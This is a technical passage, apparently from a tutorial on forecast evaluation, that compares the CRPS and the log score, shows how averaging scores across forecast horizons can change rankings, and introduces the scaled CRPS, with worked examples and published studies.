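B's win at 3 makes up for about two losses at the centre on the CRPS and eleven on the log score. Far from the centre, the CRPS of a normal forecast is close to $|y-\mu|-\sigma/\sqrt\pi$, so it grows by one unit per unit of distance whatever the spread. B's lead over A therefore never exceeds $(2-0.5)/\sqrt\pi$, or 0.85, however extreme the outcome. On the log score, the lead grows with the square of the distance, without limit.

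A single case can therefore decide which forecaster has the better average log score. Suppose one forecaster always issues a standard normal distribution, and a rival issues a Student's $t$ distribution with five degrees of freedom, rescaled to the same variance. Over 99 ordinary cases, the first forecaster's log score is better by 0.1 each time, a total lead of 9.9. The next outcome is 6, where her log score is worse by 10.5, so her average over all 100 cases is worse than her rival's. The CRPS at that outcome is nearly the same for both forecasts, 5.44 for the normal and 5.46 for the $t$.

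The two scores rank A and B differently because they measure errors in probability differently. The excess CRPS integrates squared differences between probabilities, while the excess log score averages the logarithm of a ratio. For example, an outcome more than two standard deviations from the centre has a true chance of 4.6%, but A gives it 0.006% and B gives it 32%. B's error is much larger as a difference, but A's is larger as a ratio, since she understates the chance about 700-fold and B overstates it only sevenfold.

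Machete (2012), in *Contrasting Probabilistic Scoring Rules*, compares forecasts whose errors are the same size but opposite in sign. The CRPS rates them equally because it squares the errors. Machete proves that, under certain conditions on the shape of the error, the log score is better for the more uncertain forecast. For a yes-or-no event, the CRPS reduces to the Brier score. If a drought has a 10% chance, forecasts of 1% and 19% have the same excess Brier score, 0.0081. Their expected log scores, where lower is better, are 0.470 and 0.356, while a forecast of 10% would score 0.325. Machete recommends the log score for droughts because water companies that underestimate the risk may fail to restrict use in time.

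Distance from the outcome can also reverse the ranking in a single case. *Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format* compares two forecasts of a count, such as the number of hospital beds needed on one day. Forecast $F$ has a mean of 60 and a standard deviation of 31, and forecast $G$ has a mean of 80 and a standard deviation of 27. The outcome is 190. $F$ has the heavier upper tail and assigns 190 about 1.4 times the probability that $G$ does, so $F$ has the better log score, 9.37 against 9.69. But most of $G$'s probability lies closer to 190, so $G$ has the better weighted interval score, which approximates the CRPS, at 88.9 against 105.3. These two interval scores come from *Correction* (Bracher, Ray and colleagues, 2022), which replaced slightly wrong values in the original article. A hospital that prepared for the 95% quantile would have had 118 beds under $F$ and 128 under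 $G$, both far too few, but $G$ would have been more useful.

### Models fitted to one score

The two scores also influence forecasters differently before any comparison, because many forecasters fit their models by minimising a score on past data. Buchweitz, Romano and Tibshirani (2025), in *Asymmetric Penalties Underlie Proper Loss Functions in Probabilistic Forecasting*, show that a broad class of proper scores, including the CRPS and the log score, penalises over- and underestimates of a parameter unequally. They also show that this asymmetry makes hedging possible when the outcomes to be forecast no longer follow the distribution of the past data (distribution shift).

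Whether a score penalizes a forecast more for being too narrow or too wide can depend on how we measure the error. A's and B's standard deviations are wrong by the same factor, but A's is too small by 0.5 and B's is too large by 1. A forecaster who states 1.5 is too large by 0.5, and her excess CRPS is only 0.028, compared with A's 0.046. Her excess log score is also lower than A's. The scores' disagreement over A and B therefore doesn't mean that the CRPS always rewards narrow forecasts.

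Fitting by the CRPS tends to produce narrower distributions than fitting by the log score when the model is too simple. Suppose the true standard deviation is 0.5 on half of all days and 2 on the rest, and a forecaster can't tell the days apart. Given what she knows, the ideal forecast is a mixture of two normal distributions, but her software can only issue a single normal distribution. The standard deviation with the best expected score is 1.15 on the CRPS and 1.46 on the log score. *Enforcing tail calibration when training probabilistic forecast models* (Wessel, Schillinger and colleagues, 2025) describes it as well known that fitting by the CRPS gives narrower distributions than maximum likelihood. The Pacific Northwest pressure forecasts showed the same pattern.

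Martin, Loaiza-Maya and colleagues (2020), in *Optimal probabilistic forecasts*, measured the consequences on simulated financial returns. They fitted the same model twice, once by each score, and compared the two versions on 5,000 one-step forecasts. The model assumed normal shocks and a simple rule for how volatility changes. In one simulation these assumptions were correct. In others, volatility was more persistent than the model allowed and the shocks had heavier tails, following a Student's $t$ distribution. With the signs reversed so that lower is better, the averages were:

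| True process | Fitted by | Log score | CRPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same as the model | Log score | 1.510 | 0.624 |
| | CRPS | 1.510 | 0.624 |
| Persistent volatility, 10 degrees of freedom | Log score | **2.517** | 1.678 |
| | CRPS | 2.525 | **1.677** |
| Persistent volatility, 3 degrees of freedom | Log score | **2.335** | 1.248 |
| | CRPS | 2.452 | **1.233** |

The choice of score for fitting made no difference when the model was correct, as Patton's result implies for large samples. With a wrong model, each version did better on the score used to fit it, and the gap was larger with heavier tails. If the two scores rank two published models differently, the reason may therefore be only that their developers trained them on different scores.

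### Two ways to weight the tails

An evaluator who thinks the CRPS penalizes A too little might try to correct this by giving the tails more weight. The result depends on whether the weights apply to thresholds or to quantiles.

Suppose the weighted CRPS counts only thresholds more than two standard deviations from the centre. A's excess score is then 0.0002 and B's is 0.025, so A's advantage becomes far greater. At a threshold of 2, the true chance of a higher outcome is 2.3%, but A states 0.003% and B states 15.9%. The score still squares the difference between the stated and true probabilities. A's stated probability is too low, so her error can't exceed the small true probability.

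The quantile form of the CRPS averages pinball losses over quantile levels. A's expected loss is lower than B's at all levels between about 4% and 96%, except at the median, where they tie. B's is lower at more extreme levels. At 99%, for example, the expected pinball loss is 0.072 for A and 0.047 for B, against an ideal 0.027. If a bank set aside A's 99% quantile as a reserve, the reserve would be too small 12% of the time. With B's quantile, it would almost never be too small, but it would be twice as large as necessary. An average that gives enough weight to the extreme quantiles will therefore rank B first.

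The log score can also focus on the tails. Martin and colleagues use the censored likelihood score, which equals the usual log score when the outcome falls in the region of interest. For any other outcome, it equals minus the logarithm of the total probability the forecast placed outside the region. If the region is everything beyond two standard deviations, A's excess is 0.316 and B's is 0.253, so B still ranks first, though by a smaller margin than on the full log score.

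### Conflicts in published comparisons

We need to check each score's sign convention before concluding that two published results conflict. Boero, Smith and Wallis (2011), in *Scoring rules and survey density forecasts*, compare two sets of 36 quarterly forecasts of UK inflation two years ahead, one averaged from a survey of outside forecasters and the other from the Bank of England's Monetary Policy Committee. On the ranked probability score, the version of the CRPS for ordered categories, lower is better, and the survey scored 0.566 to the committee's 0.596. On the log score, higher is better because the paper reports the logarithm without a minus sign in front, and the survey again did better, with −1.465 to the committee's −1.535. Reading lower as better for both scores would wrongly favor the committee on the log score. Neither difference was statistically significant.

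The two scores conflict mainly when they rank the survey's individual respondents. Four of the 16 regular respondents gave zero probability to the range that turned out to contain inflation, on 12 occasions in total, so their log scores are infinite. One of the four did this five times and still had the third-best ranked probability score. Boero and colleagues did not use the log score to rank individuals. They considered replacing each zero with a small positive probability, but the ranking would then have depended on the value chosen.

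In the FluSight influenza contest, two related models called FluOutlook had fairly good average CRPS but exceptionally poor log scores. The averages cover forecasts one to four weeks ahead. *Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format* attributes the difference to forecasts with a fairly accurate centre but too little spread and tails that were too light, which is A's error. The same three of the 26 models took the top three places under every score.

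The two scores can favor different models, as they do when Ferreira and colleagues compare economic models with and without skewed shocks using tail-weighted versions of both. One quarter ahead, the model with skewed shocks had a 16% lower CRPS for the gap between US corporate and government bond yields, but a worse log score and the same RMSE. For output growth, it had a 3% higher CRPS but a better log score.

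The paper also compares the skewed model with a restricted version in which volatility and skewness have no effect on the economy. For US output growth, averaged over horizons of one to eight quarters, the full model's log score was better by a total of 1,085 in the paper's units. The pandemic quarters contributed 1,108, so the full model's log score was slightly worse in the rest of the sample. Its CRPS was 1.2% worse overall and 4.4% worse in the pandemic quarters.

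### Choosing between them

The main argument for the CRPS is that a few very bad forecasts dominate it less easily than they do the log score, and that it gives credit for being close. *Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format* recommends distance-sensitive scores for COVID-19 because large misses were likely and health officials benefit from forecasts that come close. It adds the practical reason that the reported quantiles don't show how much density a forecaster placed outside her 98% intervals. With more than 50 US states and territories, even a perfectly calibrated forecaster will see about one outcome a week fall there, so an evaluator would have to guess the density in the cases that matter most to the log score.

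The reply is that an evaluator needs to know about some of those disastrous cases. A forecaster who gives a one-in-a-million chance to something that happens every few years has made a serious error, even if her forecasts are close on most days, yet the error barely affects her CRPS. Machete defends the log score's heavy penalty on these grounds and notes that the standard advice in probability is already to avoid giving zero probability to anything possible.

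This defence is strongest when forecasters mean the tiny probabilities they state. The Bank of England survey is a poor example of this. In nine of the 12 forecasts that gave the outcome zero probability, all the stated probabilities were multiples of 10%, so the log score could easily be treating a rounded 3% as a claim that the outcome was impossible.

The choice of score should therefore depend on how the forecast will be used. If losses grow roughly with the forecast's distance from the outcome, as in staffing a hospital ward or stocking a shop, the CRPS is closer to the actual loss. If people will act on the stated probabilities of rare events, as an insurer does, A's forecast is dangerous and the log score penalizes it. If the decision depends on one known quantile, such as the bank's 99% reserve, the pinball loss at that level is better than either score.

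### What to inspect when they conflict

The reason the rankings differ is usually quicker to find in the individual cases than in the averages. We can subtract one forecaster's score from the other's in each case and sort the differences by size. If a few cases determine the ranking by log score, the evaluator should look at what happened in them and report the average with and without them. The ranking itself should still include them, because excluding cases based on their outcomes recreates the forecaster's dilemma. The CRPS needs the same check because its differences are in the units of the data, so large states and weeks of high activity can dominate an average over many locations.

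The next step is to check calibration. With ideal forecasts, 10% of the values $F(y)$ fall below 0.05 or above 0.95. The share is 41% for A and 0.1% for B, so a histogram of these values would show that A's forecasts are too narrow and B's are too wide, which the disagreement between the two scores does not show.

A normal-looking histogram can still hide errors in the tails. Wessel and colleagues describe a separate check for outcomes above a chosen threshold. First, the average forecast probability of exceeding the threshold should match how often it happens. Second, among the cases that do exceed it, the outcomes should follow the part of the forecast distribution above the threshold. To test this, we compute

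$$\frac{F(y)-F(t)}{1-F(t)}$$

for each outcome $y$ above the threshold $t$, and check that the values spread evenly between 0 and 1. In a study of UK wind speeds, several kinds of forecasting model failed the tail check, including flexible machine-learned ones. Changing the training score to emphasise extremes improved the tails but made the forecasts of ordinary winds less well calibrated.

If the checks suggest that the spread is wrong, the forecaster can estimate a correction on earlier data, and the evaluator can score the corrected forecasts on later data. For A and B this removes the conflict, because both become the ideal forecast. A conflict that remains after the correction probably comes from the shape of the distributions or from what each forecaster knows. In the crisis example, no correction would help, because both forecasts are already ideal given the information behind them.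 It is better there to combine what the two forecasters know, because a forecaster who sees both signals has an expected CRPS of 0.564 and an expected log score of 1.419, both better than either forecaster's own scores.

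## Turning scores at many horizons into one number

A forecaster who issues distributions for several horizons at every origin gets a table of scores, with one row per origin and one column per horizon. To rank forecasters by a single number, an evaluator has to average over that table. The result depends on the order of the averaging, which cells are empty, and how much weight each column gets.

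### From the table to the average

Suppose the observations end at time 5, and a forecaster has issued forecasts for one to four steps ahead from each of the origins 1 to 4. These are the outcomes available for scoring them:

| Origin | 1 step | 2 steps | 3 steps | 4 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $y_2$ | $y_3$ | $y_4$ | $y_5$ |
| 2 | $y_3$ | $y_4$ | $y_5$ | – |
| 3 | $y_4$ | $y_5$ | – | – |
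| 4 | $y_5$ | – | – | – |

The evaluator first scores every filled cell, which gives $S_{t,h}=S(F_{t,h},\,y_{t+h})$. She then averages down each column, over its $n_h$ filled cells, to get a score for each horizon. Finally she averages across the columns with weights $w_h$ that sum to one:

$$\bar S_h=\frac{1}{n_h}\sum_{t}S_{t,h},\qquad \bar S=\sum_{h=1}^{H}w_h\,\bar S_h.$$

With equal weights, each $w_h$ is $1/H$. Gneiting and Raftery note that sums of proper scores are proper, so the weighted average is also proper if the evaluator fixes the weights in advance. A forecaster then can't expect to gain by misreporting her distribution at any horizon.

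For the random walk, we can fill in the expected column scores of three forecasters from earlier sections: the ideal forecaster, the overconfident one who states a variance of 1 at every horizon, and the one whose data arrive one step late.

| Score | Forecaster | 1 step | 2 steps | 3 steps | 4 steps | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CRPS | Ideal | 0.564 | 0.798 | 0.977 | 1.128 | 0.867 |
| | Overconfident | 0.564 | 0.818 | 1.032 | 1.220 | 0.908 |
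| | Late-data | 0.798 | 0.977 | 1.128 | 1.262 | 1.041 |
| Log score | Ideal | 1.419 | 1.766 | 1.968 | 2.112 | 1.816 |
| | Overconfident | 1.419 | 1.919 | 2.419 | 2.919 | 2.169 |
| | Late-data | 1.766 | 1.968 | 2.112 | 2.224 | 2.017 |

The overconfident forecaster ranks second on average CRPS and last on average log score. Her log score is still better than the late-data forecaster's at one and two steps, so her last place comes entirely from the two longer horizons.

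### Missing outcomes at long horizons

If every cell is filled and the horizons have equal weights, averaging all the cells at once gives the same CRPS or log score as averaging column by column, but with empty cells it doesn't. The table of outcomes above has ten filled cells, four in the first column and one in the last, so pooling them gives the horizons weights of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. The ideal forecaster's expected CRPS falls from 0.867 with equal weights to 0.773, although her forecasts are the same.

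Pooling can also change the ranking. With equal weights, the late-data forecaster has a better log score than the overconfident one (2.017 against 2.169), but when we pool the ten cells its score is worse (1.941 against 1.919). The effect shrinks as the sample grows. With 200 origins and four horizons, the pooled weights fall only from 25.2% at the shortest horizon to 24.8% at the longest. The effect matters when the longest horizon is a large part of the evaluation period.

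Averaging by column keeps the weights as stated, but the columns then cover different cases. In the small table, $y_5$ supplies a quarter of the one-step column and all of the four-step column. If a crisis struck at time 5, forecasts would seem to get worse with the horizon much faster than they really do.

One remedy is to use only origins that have an outcome at every horizon. Vercellino does this for his share-price forecasts, which reach up to 160 trading days ahead. His 104 origins end on February 10, 2026, so the last 160-day outcome falls on September 30, shortly before his data end. This excludes short-horizon forecasts that he could have scored from later origins. Ferreira and colleagues likewise use no origins after the end of 2021, with data to the end of 2023 and a longest horizon of eight quarters.

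Another remedy is to fix the outcomes and let the origins vary. Lau and McSharry (2010), in *Approaches for Multi-Step Density Forecasts with Application to Aggregated Wind Power*, forecast the combined output of 64 Irish wind farms in 15-minute steps up to a day ahead. They score forecasts of the same 5,504 values at each of the 96 horizons. Differences in score between horizons therefore can't come from different outcomes, though the forecasts of any one outcome start from different origins.

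The evaluator must use the same cells for every forecaster, whichever cells she chooses. Suppose the late-data forecaster submits only one-step forecasts while the ideal forecaster submits all four horizons. Averaging the scores for whatever each has submitted gives 0.798 for the late-data forecaster and 0.867 for the ideal one. The worse forecaster gets the better (lower) average because it skipped the longer horizons, which are harder to forecast.

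Gaps can also come from operational failures, and how to handle them depends on what the evaluator wants to know. The Met Office's *Global NWP Index documentation* (2010) describes a single index of the skill of the UK weather service's global model. When a model run fails, customers get a backup forecast that is 12 hours older, and the index leaves these backups out. That makes sense for tracking the model's quality, but someone grading the service customers received should include them.

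### Where to take the square root

The order of averaging matters for RMSE even when the table is full. In the random walk, the ideal forecaster's RMSEs at one to four steps are 1, 1.414, 1.732 and 2, and their mean is 1.537. If we average the squared errors over all cells first and take the root at the end, we get

$$\sqrt{\frac{1+2+3+4}{4}}=1.581.$$

The pooled RMSE is never smaller than the mean of the RMSEs, and it is larger whenever the RMSEs differ across horizons, because squaring gives extra weight to large errors. This can reverse a ranking. A forecaster with RMSEs of 1 and 3 at two horizons has a mean of 2, while one with 2.1 at both has a mean of 2.1. Their pooled RMSEs are 2.24 and 2.1, so the second forecaster ranks higher after pooling. Vercellino takes the root at the end. Either choice is defensible, but studies that choose differently report different quantities.

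A skill score is one minus the ratio of a forecaster's score to a benchmark's. To combine horizons, an evaluator can average the scores before dividing or average the skill scores afterwards, and the choice can change the sign of the result. Vercellino's method, Flowz, adds a learned distribution of past errors to an existing forecast. One of the forecasts he starts from is an EWMA model, which projects an exponentially weighted moving average of recent price changes. At 5, 10 and 20 days, the skill of Flowz over this model is −3.5%, −3.6% and +6.4%, which averages to −0.2%. Vercellino divides the mean scores instead and reports +1.4%. His result is positive because the 20-day scores, where Flowz beats the EWMA model, are the largest and so have the most weight in his means.

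### Averaging log scores multiplies likelihoods

The average log score over $H$ horizons is

$$-\frac1H\sum_{h=1}^{H}\log f_h(y_{t+h})=-\log\left[\prod_{h=1}^{H}f_h(y_{t+h})\right]^{1/H},$$

so averaging log scores amounts to taking the geometric mean of the predictive likelihoods. The ideal forecaster's average of 1.816 corresponds to a geometric mean density of $e^{-1.816}$, or 0.163.

The arithmetic mean can give the opposite ranking. Suppose forecaster A gives the outcomes at two horizons densities of 0.4 and 0.001, and forecaster B gives both a density of 0.1:

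| Forecaster | Densities | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean | Average log score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.4 and 0.001 | **0.2005** | 0.02 | 3.91 |
| B | 0.1 and 0.1 | 0.1 | **0.1** | **2.30** |

A's arithmetic mean is twice B's, but its geometric mean is a fifth of B's. The arithmetic mean barely reflects A's failure at the second horizon. If A's density there were a thousand times smaller, the arithmetic mean would fall only from 0.2005 to 0.2000, while the average log score would rise from 3.91 to 7.37.

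We should use the geometric mean because the raw density is not a proper score at any single horizon. As the Pacific Northwest pressure forecasts showed, it rewards distributions that are far too narrow, and averaging over horizons doesn't fix that.

The earlier advice to average densities over parameter draws before taking the logarithm still applies, because those draws together make up one forecast of one outcome. Each horizon has its own forecast and outcome, so each needs its own logarithm.

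### A score for each step or for the total

A column labelled "four quarters ahead" can refer to growth in the fourth quarter or to total growth over all four. Ferreira and colleagues use the total for output and inflation, even though their model describes growth quarter by quarter.

Even an ideal forecaster's average score depends heavily on whether quarterly or cumulative growth is scored. Suppose quarterly growth rates are independent and standard normal. The ideal forecast of growth in any one quarter then has an expected CRPS of 0.564, however far ahead that quarter is, so the average over four quarters is also 0.564. Cumulative growth follows the random walk, so its expected CRPS averages 0.867 over the four horizons and is 1.128 for the four-quarter total alone.

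The average score over the steps also differs from the score for their total, because errors in different steps can cancel. If two forecasters predict a shop's sales for two weeks, one might be 2 pallets too high in the first week and 2 too low in the second, while the other is 1 pallet too high in both. Their mean absolute errors are 2 and 1 pallets, but their errors for the two-week total are 0 and 2. The second forecaster is more useful if the shop gets a delivery every week, and the first is more useful if one delivery has to cover both weeks. Quaedvlieg (2019), in *Multi-Horizon Forecast Comparison*, also distinguishes the average loss from the loss of the average, and describes the average as just one aspect of the path. To forecast the distribution of a total, a forecaster also has to specify how the weeks depend on each other, which scores for separate horizons don't measure.

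### Choosing the weights

Equal weights are the usual default, but choosing them is still a judgement about which horizons matter. Quaedvlieg mentions weights that decay with the horizon as the other obvious candidate, and points out that the user has to decide how far a good result at one horizon makes up for a bad one at another. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), which proposes a measure of both forecast accuracy and stability, also lists piecewise weights that change at set horizons, such as the boundaries of an operational cycle. A factory that can't change its production for the next two weeks could give those weeks zero weight.

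The Met Office derives its weights from its agreed mission. For sea-level pressure in the Northern Hemisphere, forecasts one to five days ahead have weights of 10, 8, 6, 4 and 4. Winds at 250 hPa, roughly 10 km up, count only in one-day forecasts. Across all variables and regions, one-day forecasts get 53 of the 100 points, two-day forecasts 21, three-day forecasts 14, and four- and five-day forecasts 6 each. The index combines skill scores based on squared errors, but an evaluator could weight the CRPS in the same way.

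Such weights can decide a comparison. Someone who cares mostly about the near future might deliberately choose 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 for the random walk. Pooling produced these same weights by accident, and they again put the overconfident forecaster ahead of the late-data forecaster on the log score, but readers can now see the weights and disagree with them.

Choosing which horizons to score also affects the weighting. Vercellino gives equal weight to horizons of 5, 10, 20, 40, 80 and 160 trading days, so half the weight falls on the first 20 days. An average over all 160 days would give those days only an eighth of the weight, and the result would be quite different. Scores also usually grow with the horizon, so longer horizons tend to influence the average more even when the weights are equal.

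### Tables by horizon and single figures

Macroeconomists usually publish a separate score for each horizon without combining them into one number. Ferreira and colleagues give separate results for each of eight quarters. *Origins and Nature of Macroeconomic Instability in Vector Autoregressions* (Amir-Ahmadi, Mlikota and Stevanović, 2025) reports the CRPS at one, two, four and eight quarters for several models whose parameters drift over time. For inflation, the models score about the same one and two quarters ahead. The differences widen at four and eight quarters, where the standard model's distributions tend to be too spread out. An average over the horizons would show that the standard model is worse, but not that the problem is at long horizons.

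Machine-learning benchmarks compare many models on many data sets, and they usually give each model one score per task. *Forking-Sequences* (2025) sums the CRPS over all series, origins and horizons, then divides by the sum of the absolute outcomes. *WhatIf-Bench* (2026), which tests forecasts of the effects of interventions, also reduces the forecast for a whole task to one number per metric before any averaging over tasks.

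Tasks can have very different lengths. *Dr-CiK* (Tang, Williams and colleagues, 2026) tests whether forecasting systems can use written documents, on 279 tasks with horizons from 15 to 2,798 steps. Relevant text improved the scaled CRPS of a system called MoiraiAgent from 0.357 to 0.228. That is a large gain, but readers can't tell from a single figure whether the text helped with the first few steps or the last few hundred.

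To combine tasks, benchmarks often divide each model's score by that of a simple baseline and take the geometric mean of the ratios. *t0* (2026) describes this procedure for GIFT-Eval, a standard benchmark with 97 tasks. *fev-bench* (2025) explains that ratios of ½ and 2 have a geometric mean of 1, whereas their arithmetic mean is 1.25. The benchmark also limits each ratio to between 0.01 and 100, so that one extreme task can't dominate the result. This geometric mean across tasks is unrelated to the geometric mean of likelihoods.

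Some benchmarks keep horizons separate until later in the averaging. *Mix, Don't Pick* (2026) treats each combination of data set and horizon in GIFT-Eval as a separate task, and also reports results by subject area and horizon. Readers can then see how a model does on long forecasts as well as overall.

### When ranks cross

If one forecaster has the better score at every horizon, she has the better average under any weights. Quaedvlieg calls this uniform superiority, as opposed to superiority on average. When each forecaster is better at some horizons, the weights determine who has the better average, and that forecaster may be the wrong choice for a particular use.

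Lau and McSharry give a clear example with two simple benchmarks for wind power. The persistence forecast centres on the latest observation. The other forecast is a weighted average of the distributions of output over the past one to fourteen days, and is the same for every horizon. The CRPS is a fraction of the wind farms' total capacity:

| Forecast | 1 hour | 6 hours | 12 hours | 24 hours | Mean of the four |
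|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persistence | **0.019** | **0.077** | **0.111** | 0.137 | **0.086** |
| Recent distribution | 0.098 | 0.111 | 0.120 | **0.127** | 0.114 |

Persistence wins easily on average, but a grid operator who schedules power stations a day ahead should prefer the recent distribution. With the other three horizons weighted equally, the 24-hour column would need about 80% of the total weight before the average agreed with her. (Lau and McSharry's best model beats both benchmarks at all four horizons.)

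In Vercellino's experiment, the average over the six horizons gives more weight to the longer ones. Flowz has a mean CRPS of 16.5, against 22.5 for the EWMA model it starts from, a reduction of 26%. But the EWMA model is better at 5 and 10 days, so it would suit someone who trades weekly better. Flowz overtakes it only between 10 and 20 days. The ranking can also change twice as the horizon grows. When Ferreira and colleagues compare their full model of US output with its restricted version, the ratio of the RMSEs is 1.009 at one quarter, 0.982 at three and 1.008 at eight. The full model is therefore slightly worse at both ends, although the average ratio of 0.994 suggests a small advantage at all horizons.

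Quaedvlieg notes that when forecasts are compared at many horizons, even the true model will probably do worse than a competitor at some horizon by chance. He compares direct forecasts of production workers' earnings, which use a separate model for each horizon from 2 to 24 months, with iterated forecasts, which apply a one-month model repeatedly. The direct forecasts did better at most horizons. The iterated forecasts did better at six, but their lead was not statistically significant.

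If a crossing looks real, an evaluator may not need to choose one forecaster for all horizons. She can use each where it is better, provided she picks the switching point on earlier data. She can also mix the two distributions. *A Verifier from the Past* (2026) shows that, for any outcome, the CRPS of a mixture is never worse than the weighted average of its members' scores, as long as the weights don't depend on the outcome. This holds at each horizon, so it also holds for the average over horizons.

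For the random walk at four steps, an equal mixture of the overconfident and late-data forecasts has an expected CRPS of 1.169, better than either forecast alone (1.220 and 1.262). At one step, the mixture scores 0.623, which is better than the average of the two forecasts' scores but worse than the overconfident forecaster's 0.564. Her forecast is ideal at that horizon, so mixing it with another can only make it worse.

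## How much each horizon counts in the average

Even with equal weights, long horizons can count more in the average, because some scores penalize the same proportional mistake more at long horizons than at short ones. For example, stating one and a half times the true spread of the random walk raises the expected CRPS by 0.028 at one step and by 0.112 at sixteen steps. The increase is four times as large at sixteen steps because the true spread is four times as large.

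### Local scale invariance

Bolin and Wallin (2019), in *Local scale invariance and robustness of proper scoring rules*, worked out how much a proportional error costs at different levels of uncertainty. Suppose the true distribution has centre $\mu$ and scale $\sigma$, and the forecaster uses the right shape with slightly wrong values for both:

$$\hat\mu=\mu+t\,r_1\sigma,\qquad \hat\sigma=\sigma+t\,r_2\sigma.$$

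The constants $r_1$ and $r_2$ set the mix of the two errors, and $t$ sets their size. Both errors are proportional to $\sigma$. For the usual proper scores and a small $t$, the excess score is approximately

$$s(\sigma,r_1,r_2)\;t^2.$$

Bolin and Wallin call a score *locally scale invariant* if $s$ doesn't depend on the centre or scale of the true distribution. The log score has this property. $s$ grows in proportion to $\sigma$ under the CRPS and the absolute error, and with $\sigma^2$ under the squared error.

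The table shows the excess scores of a normal forecast whose centre is wrong by half a true standard deviation:

| Measure | $\sigma=1$ | $\sigma=4$ | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error | 0.250 | 4.000 | 16 times |
| Absolute error | 0.098 | 0.391 | 4 times |
| CRPS | 0.070 | 0.279 | 4 times |
| Log score | 0.125 | 0.125 | none |

The reason is that the CRPS is a distance, in the same units as the outcome. If we stretch the outcome and the forecast by a factor of four, the CRPS becomes four times as large. The log score changes by $\log 4$ for every forecast, so its excess stays the same.

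Bolin and Wallin require only the excess to be independent of scale. If the score itself stayed the same when the forecast and the truth were stretched together, it could not depend on sharpness.

For the random walk, we can work out how much each horizon counts. Suppose a forecaster makes the same small proportional error at each of the horizons 1 to 16, and we average with equal weights. These are the shares of her total excess score:

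| Measure | Horizons 1–4 | Horizons 13–16 |
|---|---|---|
| Log score | 25% | 25% |
| CRPS | 14% | 34% |
| Squared error | 7% | 43% |

How much weight the average gives to long horizons depends on how fast uncertainty grows. In a series that keeps returning to a stable mean, uncertainty eventually levels off, and the horizons beyond that point count about equally under any of these scores.

### Each forecaster wins one horizon

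Because of this dependence on scale, the CRPS and the log score can rank two forecasters differently on average even when they agree at every horizon. For example, the random walk has a true standard deviation of 1 at one step and 4 at sixteen. Forecasters A and B (not the pair from the earlier sections) both issue normal distributions with the correct mean. A's standard deviation is correct at one step but 1.5 times the true value at sixteen, while B's is twice the true value at one step but correct at sixteen.

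| Excess score | Forecaster | 1 step | 16 steps | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CRPS | A | **0** | 0.112 | 0.112 |
| | B | 0.092 | **0** | **0.092** |
| Log score | A | **0** | 0.128 | **0.128** |
| | B | 0.318 | **0** | 0.318 |

A is best at one step and B is best at sixteen on both scores. But when the scores are averaged over horizons, B has the better CRPS and A has the better log score.

B's mistake is proportionally larger, and the log score penalizes it more. The CRPS penalizes A's smaller mistake more because it occurs where the spread is four times as large. The CRPS result is close, and A would win if the sixteen-step forecast had less than 45% of the weight. On the log score, B would win only if that forecast had more than 71% of the weight.

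An evaluator can avoid this uneven weighting of horizons by using the log score, if the forecasts have densities and the evaluator accepts its heavy penalties for outcomes in the tails. The other remedies keep a distance-based score and adjust it for scale.

### The scaled CRPS

Bolin and Wallin propose a new score, the *scaled CRPS*. With the sign reversed so that lower is better, it is

$$\mathrm{SCRPS}(F,y)=\frac{\mathbb{E}|X-y|}{\mathbb{E}|X-X'|}+\tfrac12\log\mathbb{E}|X-X'|,$$

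where $X$ and $X'$ are independent draws from the forecast, as in the distance form of the CRPS. The first term divides the distance to the outcome by the forecast's own spread, so a miss costs less if the forecaster had stated a large uncertainty. The second term charges her for that uncertainty. For the three draws 1, 2 and 4 and an outcome of 3, both average distances are 1.333, so the score is $1+\tfrac12\log 1.333$, or 1.144.

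The score is proper, and we can show this in two steps. Write $D_F$ for the average distance between two draws from the forecast and $D_G$ for the same distance under the truth. Because the CRPS is proper, the average distance between a draw from the forecast and the outcome is at least $\tfrac12(D_F+D_G)$. The expected scaled CRPS is therefore at least

$$\frac12+\frac{D_G}{2D_F}+\frac12\log D_F.$$

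This expression is lowest when $D_F=D_G$, where it equals $1+\tfrac12\log D_G$, and that is the ideal forecaster's expected score.

In the example with two horizons, A's summed excess under the scaled CRPS is 0.053 and B's is 0.137, so A scores better, as it does under the log score. The scaled CRPS uses only the two averages that the CRPS already uses, so it also works for ensembles.

Adjusting for scale can also make it easier to identify the better model. Bolin and Wallin simulated 500 series of 600 values whose volatility changed over time, and counted how often each score ranked the correct model above versions with the wrong spread. The log score and the scaled CRPS did about equally well, and the CRPS did considerably worse. All three are proper, so each would rank the correct model first in a long enough series. But volatile periods dominate the average CRPS, so calm periods contribute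 less to the comparison.

They found a similar imbalance in a model of daily pedestrian counts on 227 street segments in Stockholm. Leaving out the roughly 20 segments with the highest predicted counts halved the average CRPS. The average scaled CRPS was much less sensitive to such removals.

The scaled CRPS can't score a point forecast or an ensemble whose draws are all equal, as when every run predicts a dry day, because there is no spread to divide by. Bolin and Wallin suggest a related score with a small constant added inside the logarithm, but the user has to choose the constant, and the results depend on it.

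A third drawback of the scaled CRPS is that it can change rankings at a single horizon. For example, the earlier forecasters who stated half and twice the true spread have excess scores of 0.235 and 0.137 under the scaled CRPS, so the wider forecast ranks better, although it ranks worse under the CRPS. Switching to the scaled CRPS to balance the horizons therefore also changes how much the score penalizes narrow forecasts relative to wide ones.

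*Fast and robust cross-validation-based scoring rule inference for spatial statistics* (2024) examines a compromise score, $S_{\text{root}}$, which depends less on scale than the CRPS but is still not locally scale invariant.

### Scoring the logarithms

For quantities that grow by percentages, such as case counts in an epidemic, we can take logarithms of the forecast and the outcome and then compute the ordinary CRPS. Bosse, Abbott and colleagues (2023), in *Scoring epidemiological forecasts on transformed scales*, recommend this as a complement to the usual score. For a point forecast $\hat y$ close to the outcome $y$,

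$$|\log\hat y-\log y|\approx\frac{|\hat y-y|}{y},$$

so the score measures relative error. It also measures how well a forecaster predicted the growth rate. If cases start from a known level and grow at an average rate $r$ for $h$ weeks, and she predicted $\hat r$, the absolute error of the logarithm is $h\,|\hat r-r|$.

Bosse and colleagues tested the method on forecasts from the European COVID-19 Forecast Hub, which collected them weekly from many teams. They used seven models that had forecast cases and deaths in 32 locations, one to four weeks ahead, on at least 46 dates between March 2021 and December 2022. Because some counts were zero, they added 1 to every value before taking the logarithm.

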